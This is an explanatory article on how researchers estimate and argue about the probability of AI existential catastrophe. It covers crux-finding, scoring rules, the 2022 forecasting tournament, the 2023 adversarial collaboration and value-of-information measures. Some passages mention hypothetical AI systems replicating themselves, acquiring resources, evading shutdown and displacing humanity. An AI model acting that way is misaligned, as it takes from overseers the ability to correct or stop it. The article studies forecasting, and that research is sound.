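# Using probability estimates to make decisions when researchers disagree about the premises of AI risk

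## Cruxes, subjective probabilities and the spread of estimates of AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens with two estimates. The institute attributes the first, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The second, a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, comes from a panel of experts. Part of the gap comes from wording, since the experts answered a defined question about a tenth of humanity dying, while Amodei made a public remark. But researchers don't expect better wording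 to close the gap.

Meanwhile, laboratories have to decide whether to release a model, funders what to pay for, and governments what to regulate. An obvious first step for any of them is to find the premise the argument depends on and check it.

### Looking for the crux

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the disputed conclusion. A double crux is a claim that two parties disagree about and that is a crux for both. The usual example comes from *Double-Crux*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, in which two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it, the other thinks there are none, and either would switch sides if they changed their mind about the crocodiles. They may also disagree about how cold the water is, but if that would change neither person's verdict, it is not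 a crux and they can drop it.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, made a procedure out of this. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, set out the steps in an essay for CFAR:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a flat contradiction or a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific test case, and where possible argue about what to do rather than what to believe.
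3. Seek double cruxes. Each person looks for their own cruxes alone, then the two compare lists.
4. Test the candidate. Each person imagines the crux settled one way and then the other, and watches for any leftover reluctance to change their mind.
5. Repeat, this time on the crux itself, until the two arrive at something that research or an experiment could settle.

Sabien counts it as a success when the pair find the double crux, even if they haven't settled it yet. Both swimmers then agree that the lake is unsafe if it has crocodiles and safe if it doesn't, and the remaining question is whether it has any.

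It is hard to say how often this works. In *Double Crux*, a later chapter for CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes the technique as preliminary and says it has not been formally studied. It can fail in at least three ways, all of which can occur in disputes about AI.

The pair may have no single crux. Sabien's essay allows for people who believe something for about eight partial reasons, any five of which would be enough. A researcher who fears AI-designed pathogens, loss of control over AI systems and AI-driven war will not be much less worried if somebody rules out one of them.

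A crux may also exist but be impossible to observe in time. The swimmers can survey the lake before they get in, but researchers can't settle in advance whether an AI system much more capable than its overseers would resist correction. Experiments on present systems provide some evidence, but the decisive observation would come only when the danger is already present.

The third failure occurs when people disagree about which evidence to trust. Suppose one swimmer trusts only a sonar survey and the other trusts only the memory of the people who live on the shore. The survey finds nothing, the villagers remember attacks, and each swimmer leaves more confident. In a 1985 paper, *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin held that argument needs a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. Without that background, the parties can agree on many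 facts and still have no rational way to reach agreement. Fogelin thought the dispute over abortion was like this. Andrew Lugg replied a year later that people who begin without common ground can build it by inquiring together. In the somewhat looser sense that suits AI risk, a deep disagreement is a dispute that lasts after the parties have shared their evidence, because they differ on premises or on what counts as good evidence. One side may give most weight to step-by-step reasoning about what a goal-seeking machine would do, and the other to how rarely predictions of doom have come true.

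### Credences, odds and scores

When the parties can't find a crux, a decision-maker can still ask each of them how likely they think the bad outcome is. The answer is a subjective probability, or credence, a number from 0 to 1. A credence can be interpreted in terms of bets. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This interpretation doesn't require a long series of similar cases, so people can have credences about events that happen once or never.

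A credence has no authority just because it is stated as a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that we give a quantified guess more respect than the same guess in words because we are used to probabilities that come from tested methods.

A probability p can also be written as odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is 4 to 1 and 20% is 1 to 4. Odds make the effect of evidence easy to see, because a piece of evidence multiplies them by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

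Checking credences requires many of them, because calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events and about twenty occur, they are well calibrated at that level. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

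Scoring rules reward both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens.

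Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = q.

### Why honest people might be expected to agree

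According to a well-known argument, differing credences should not last. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and update them correctly on their private information, they cannot have different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

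Each person's number is evidence for the other. If Ann says 70% and Bob says 40%, Ann learns that Bob has seen evidence for a lower number, and she lowers hers a little. Bob learns from how far she moved and adjusts his own. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, when there are finitely many things to learn, this exchange reaches agreement after finitely many rounds, even if the two never tell each other what they saw.

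In the dispute over AI risk, the first assumption is the one that most clearly fails. Researchers start with different expectations about how new technologies behave and how fragile civilisation is, and no theorem requires them to start with the same ones. People also do not revise their beliefs as the theory requires, or trust their opponents to do so. Someone has, in effect, tested whether the numbers are at least common knowledge.

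### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly from a geopolitical forecasting competition sponsored by the US intelligence community. Participants worked in teams through four stages, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts on AI in a post written with the institute. "Extinction" means the human population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

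| Caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

These forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only about thirty AI experts answered the AI questions, but the pattern is still instructive. The experts' median probability of extinction is two hundred times the superforecasters' for 2030, thirty-seven times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, although the gap in percentage points grows with the horizon. The eightfold gap remained after four months of argument, but it is smaller than it sounds. The two medians for 2100 correspond to odds of 1 to 32 and 1 to 262, so a single piece of evidence eight times as likely in a world headed for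 extinction as in a safe one would move a superforecaster at the median to the expert median.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians (people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability), and less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes. They also found that, even with money at stake in the exchange of views, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the long run, so the estimates were not yet common knowledge.

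There are also more mundane explanations for the failure to converge. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants discussed the format. One recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply, and another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Commenters also pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is good evidence that this kind of discussion does not settle the dispute, but weaker evidence that nothing could settle it.

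The organisers also had to decide how to reward accuracy about 2100. Even waiting until then would not help much. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% about 0.00001, a difference much smaller than the penalty for one mediocre rain forecast. For questions about years after 2030, they therefore paid people for predicting what the other participants would say. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, which was lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. That could reflect better judgement. Hadshar points out that it could also reflect a small social circle whose members know one another's opinions, since the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion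 Tournament* reports that the two groups were roughly equally accurate on near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

A survey after the tournament came close to testing one natural candidate for a double crux, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour. When asked to assume that it arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who responded raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The premise therefore matters to both groups, but a sixfold gap remained after they had granted it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for better candidates with 22 people chosen because they disagreed.

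### The panel that began in 2025

While a tournament captures forecasts at one time, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys its members about once a month, with five or six new questions each time. The panel began in June 2025, and the institute plans to continue it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

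People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. The four professions also gave much the same answers, at least on the early questions, which dealt more with capabilities and adoption than with danger. People disagree within each profession, so a minister who replaced the economists on an advisory board with computer scientists should not expect the disagreement to go away.

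### What to do with the numbers

The full range of estimates is wider than the gap between any two medians. The philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. That is more than a hundred times the 0.088% from the best-scoring superforecasters, though Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome and a longer period. A life-saving measure that is worth its cost at one end of such a range may look like a waste of money at the other.

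Some decisions may not depend on who is right. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But when the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. The practical question is what a decision-maker can do with estimates that still differ a hundredfold after the people who gave them have heard each other's arguments.

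## Measuring how much a question would change each side's mind

Two people who find a double crux have agreed that a claim matters to both of them, but they haven't established how much. The answer might change one person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 5%, and the other's from 0.10% to 0.11%. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute measured this by asking people on both sides what they would believe if a given event happened. It used their answers to calculate how far each event would move them and whether it would bring them closer together.

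### Conditional forecasts

Call the catastrophe U, for "ultimate question", and the candidate crux C. A participant states three probabilities: P(U), their present probability of catastrophe; P(C), the probability that the crux event happens; and P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen, P(U|¬C), then follows, because the present probability must be the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

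P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|¬C)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with two invented participants, each with their own crux.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

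Both columns are coherent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% comes to 25%, and 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% comes to 1%. Real answers sometimes fail this check. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 1% gives the crux event a 20% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 10%. That alone contributes 2%, so their estimate if the event didn't happen would have to be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

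Neither participant can expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, since someone who expected to end up lower should lower their estimate now. The concerned participant's estimate has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7, which averages to zero. The expected size of the move, ignoring its direction, is 7.5 points for the concerned participant and just under 1 point for the sceptic.

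### Value of information

By that measure the concerned participant's question looks about eight times as useful. But the sceptic has only one percentage point to lose, and for someone at 0.1% a move to 0.2% is a doubling of the risk. The institute therefore works with the logarithmic score. The value of information of a question is the improvement a person expects in their logarithmic score on U from learning the answer to C:

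VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U))

Here D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount that someone who believes a expects to gain by reporting a instead of b. For the concerned participant, the divergence is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it does not, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. For the sceptic, the value of information is about 0.005.

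To give these figures a scale, the institute compares them with the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Without the oracle, a person with probability p expects a logarithmic score of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is called entropy. With the oracle, they expect a perfect score of zero. The oracle is therefore worth 0.562 to someone at 25% and 0.056 to someone at 1%. The concerned participant's crux is worth 5.2% of an oracle and the sceptic's is worth 9.5%. In information theory this ratio is mutual information divided by entropy, and the institute reports it as "percent of max". (The institute uses base-10 logarithms, which give smaller raw values but the same percentages.) The sceptic would move less than the concerned participant, but would learn a larger share of what the oracle could tell them.

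The answer to a question can also leave a person's estimate unchanged. In the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the study, a participant with the alias Eve gives a 3% chance of catastrophe. Eve also gives a 15% chance both that AI will feature in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not this happened. These comparisons measure only changes in belief, and working out whether an answer would improve a decision requires a separate calculation.

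### Value of discrimination

Two people may both learn from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. Value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. The institute measures disagreement between people with probabilities p and q as D(p, q) + D(q, p), which simplifies to the difference between their probabilities times the difference between the logarithms of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its value of discrimination is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

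Calculating that expectation requires a single probability for the crux event, but the two people usually assign different ones. The institute uses the geometric mean of their odds. In its example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both think catastrophe is 60% likely if it does. Alice puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 60% and would keep that estimate whether or not the technology arrived. Bob puts it at 1% and would drop to 0.4% if the technology never came. Their present disagreement, in natural logarithms, is 2.95. It would fall to zero if the technology arrived and rise to 3.53 if it did not. The geometric mean of odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, so they can expect a disagreement of about 1.77, 40% less than now.

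### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the institute applied these measures in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral moderators to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group also had eleven members, all AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

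Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either annual world output stayed under $1 trillion or the population stayed under one million. They argued on a private forum and met an opponent one to one every two weeks, in calls where each had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

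| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate accounts for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

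Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little support for the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone is hard and that extinction would take a long series of failures. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong"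 in another. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it compelling.

### What the short-term questions were worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one resolving by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. The table shows some of the questions, with the concerned group's median first in each cell and the sceptics' second. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not satisfy the coherence formula.

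| Event by 2030 | Probability of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
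| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

The best shared crux was the question about evaluators, which named METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In either its ten-minute or one-hour version, it would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

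That pair went by the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, was at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% if the evaluators found these abilities and 0.196% if they did not. Yael was at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22%. The published figure of 5.35% is a share of their logarithmic disagreement. In percentage points, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.7 in expectation, or by between 4% and 5%. A positive finding would widen the gap, but they converge on average because a negative finding is more likely and would lower Yael's estimate.

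The most divergent question was about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It would widen the gap between the median pair by about a tenth. If those researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned group, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics' own most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. Each side would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that colleagues whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only in response to strong new evidence, and doubt that participants were merely deferring to them.

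Several popular topics of public debate, including faster American economic growth, mandatory testing and whether AI becomes a partisan issue, would not change the mind of the median member of either group. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried if this happened, but eight would be less worried, reasoning that people must have kept control of any AI that useful.

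The two sides also disagreed about how much the sceptics stood to learn. The sceptics thought the METR finding so unlikely that it had almost no value to them. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated that value using the concerned group's probabilities for the finding and the sceptics' own reactions to it, the median was about 120 times as high.

These rankings are rough. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few questions near the top kept their places. Some answers also changed with more thought. For example, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% after ten minutes of thought and 17% after an hour. The disasters would have raised the group's estimate of catastrophe based on the first answer, but lowered it based on the second.

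### What had happened by late 2026

At least one of the 37 questions now appears to have an answer. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was found with AI. For the question to be formally settled, a panel must still rule that the key pieces of the proof came from prompting an AI system. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, which does not fit the idea that the sceptics doubt the risk because they underrate the technology. But by the participants' forecasts, the news should barely change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's estimate would go to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would be 20%, slightly lower than if no such proof had been found.

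There is also new evidence on the question about mandatory testing, but no clear answer. A June 2026 executive order set up what it calls a voluntary framework, which gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. The concerned group had thought mandatory testing much more likely than the other group did, at 80% against 10%, but neither group's median would change however the question is resolved. The METR question, which matters more, runs until the end of 2030.

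### Why one question rarely closes a large gap

The rules of probability limit how much a sceptic can expect to learn. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.6% × 20% accounts for all of the 0.12%. The limit is much looser in the other direction, since someone at 20% could coherently give up to an 80% chance to seeing evidence that would lower their estimate to 0.12%. A strong crux for these two groups would therefore most likely be something that could reassure the concerned group. The only event in the set that would take that group's median below 6% was a theoretical solution to alignment, which they thought 5% likely.

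If two people agree on how likely an event is, they cannot expect learning whether it happened to narrow the gap between them. Each person's present probability is the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. When they share those weights, the difference between them also averages out to the present difference, so if one answer would shrink the gap, the other must widen it. Blake and Yael can expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely the METR finding is.

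A powerful shared crux thus needs two people who disagree sharply about whether something will happen but largely agree about what would follow if it did. Such a crux can exist even when their estimates of catastrophe are far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person at 1% and another at 40% who agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but who put the chance of such growth at 1% and 44%. Learning whether the growth occurred would remove about 99% of their disagreement. The real groups often disagreed sharply about whether something would happen, but they never largely agreed about what would follow. They put the chance of a positive finding by METR at 25% and 1%, but after such a finding their median estimates of catastrophe would still be 25% and 1%. No answer to any of the 37 questions would bring the group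 medians within a factor of ten of each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute offers a simpler reason in its summary of the project: if one question could settle so large a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. This is plausible for people who have argued for months, since they would have found the question and looked for evidence on it, but the imaginary pair shows that it isn't always true.

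### Conditional trees

If the answer to one question would change minds only slightly, the answers to several might change them more. The collaboration could not test this because its organisers did not ask for forecasts conditional on more than one event. Two questions worth 5% each might be worth nearly 10% together, or little more than 5% if they measure the same thing. Questions about whether an AI is found to replicate autonomously and whether an AI writes and deploys better AI might overlap in this way.

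In a separate project called conditional trees, the institute's researchers use forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. The tree starts from the present estimate and forks on an informative near-term question. Each branch then gets a further question, chosen on the assumption that the branch's answer has come true. The concerned participant above would be at 29.7% if the first event failed to happen. Suppose that on this branch a second event has a 30% chance, and that the estimate would move to 50% if it happened and 21% if it did not. These numbers are coherent, since 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 21% = 29.7%. The first question was worth 5.2% of an oracle, and the two together are worth about 11%.

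A full tree of ten yes-or-no questions requires 1,024 separate estimates of the probability of catastrophe, one for each endpoint, and most endpoints describe combinations of events that nobody has thought about. A usable tree therefore has to be short or leave most of its branches unexplored.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when the questions covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. One set of questions covered AI-caused extinction, the loss of half the world's population through AI systems acting against human intentions, and an AI-caused fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

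| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group's median for some such outcome was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of this convergence comes from the wider list of harms, so it doesn't show that the groups disagree mainly about timing. Their final medians for existential catastrophe before 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160, while their medians for the wider list by the same deadline differed by a factor of less than five. The milder harms account for most of that narrowing, since the concerned group still put the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

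The two groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But when asked when AI would displace humanity as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics attributed the delay to tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the chance that societies would choose not to deploy such systems or find them too expensive.

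### Which side has the extraordinary claim

Rosenberg and colleagues saw a difference behind the forecasts in how the two groups reason about anything unprecedented. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside machines smarter than they are.

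A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the same split as arithmetic. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small number. The concerned group does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and also gets a small number. Each calculation is valid if its list is complete and each probability accounts for the steps before it. The two sides disagree about which outcome to treat as the default, and no forecasting question that resolves by 2030 addresses that directly.

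### A limit of argument or of the design

The peer-reviewed account of the project is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It is not clear whether the limits it explores apply to argument in general or only to this way of organising it.

Several features of the design made the two sides less likely to converge. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and drew the sceptics from those whose estimates were still below 1% in a tournament meant to persuade them. Most of the conditional forecasts took ten minutes. The cruxes had to resolve within about seven years, although the disputed event could happen at any time in the following seventy years.

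The participants also had no experiment to run. Elsewhere in science, opponents in an adversarial collaboration jointly design decisive tests, according to Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Even with such tests, people change their minds slowly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scientists who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. These are self-reports about disputes with much lower stakes, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that the AI groups were not unusually stubborn.

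The project is strong evidence that more time and better listening would not be enough to resolve the disagreement. These participants had both, and at the end the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. The project is weaker evidence about how new facts would change people's estimates, because people may be poor judges of how they will react. For example, the concerned group's forecasts implied that new American AI policies would change their estimates only slightly. Within weeks, three of its members had lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

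## Wording the question

The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates in the spring of 2023 did so because of something they had learned about politics. Many readers would assume the estimates were judgements about machines, but they covered both. A probability of catastrophe has a definite meaning only if the question specifies the outcome, the deadline, the cause and the policies that the forecaster should assume. "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of AI catastrophe, leaves all four to the person answering.

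### Outcome, deadline and cause

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define, though it still needs a threshold, such as the 2022 tournament's 5,000 survivors. But it excludes futures in which people survive and never regain control of their affairs. Unrecoverable collapse covers more of those futures, but "unrecoverable" has no natural test, so the 2023 collaboration's definition extended to a million years. Nobody will ever check an outcome over that span, but the definition makes the forecasters imagine the same thing. Statisticians could confirm that 10% of humanity had died within a five-year period, but a world that suffered such a loss might recover, as Europe did after losing a larger share of its people to the Black Death.

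The choice of outcome also changes how far apart people seem to be. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but their median for AI killing 10% of people was less than six times as high. The gaps were smaller for disasters from any cause. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%. For the death of 10% of people, the figures were 20% and 9%. Elsewhere in the interview, speaking from memory, he gave 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction from AI. The actual estimates for AI were 3% and 0.38%, so confusing the two questions at least doubled both numbers.

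Deadlines matter even more. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 150 times their median for 2030.

Respondents do not always pay attention to details of wording. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to its methods *FAQ*, each of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 got one of three versions at random. The median was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances", with or without a 100-year deadline. It was 10% when the cause was human inability to control AI, although that is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each version, and answers bunch at round numbers, so the difference between 5% and 10% may not mean much. AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust.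 They could also mean that many respondents reacted to the general idea of AI ruining the future and paid little attention to the definition.

AI Impacts also acknowledges a drawback of asking about such a broad outcome. Some respondents wrote about harms other than extinction, and nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to people losing control. Calling it a 5% risk of extinction in a headline therefore overstates the result.

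### What the forecaster assumes about policy

Suppose a government is deciding whether to license AI companies. It asks two advisers for their P(doom), and both answer 8.5%. The first thinks catastrophe has a 40% chance without licensing and a 5% chance with it, and is 90% sure the government will choose licensing. The second thinks catastrophe has a 9% chance without licensing and an 8% chance with it, and puts the chance of licensing at 50%.

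First adviser: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

Second adviser: 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 9% = 8.5%

The first adviser thinks licensing would cut the risk by 35 percentage points, and the second thinks it would cut the risk by one. The government needs to know that difference, but it can't work it out from the 8.5%. Acting on that number could even do harm, because if ministers find it reassuring and drop the licensing plan, the first adviser's estimate rises to 40%. A government that is choosing the policy can't use an estimate that includes a guess about that policy, although an insurer who only wants to know what will happen can.

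The remedy is to ask for the probability under a stated baseline, and then again with the policy added. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the difference the policy's absolute risk mitigation, and suggest ranking policies by how much risk they remove per dollar. They would have forecasters assume that the policy takes effect immediately. This is impossible in practice, but the assumption keeps forecasters from mixing their judgement of whether the policy works with a guess about when politicians will adopt it. Without it, a steep carbon tax could look useless merely because a forecaster expects it to come after Florida has already flooded.

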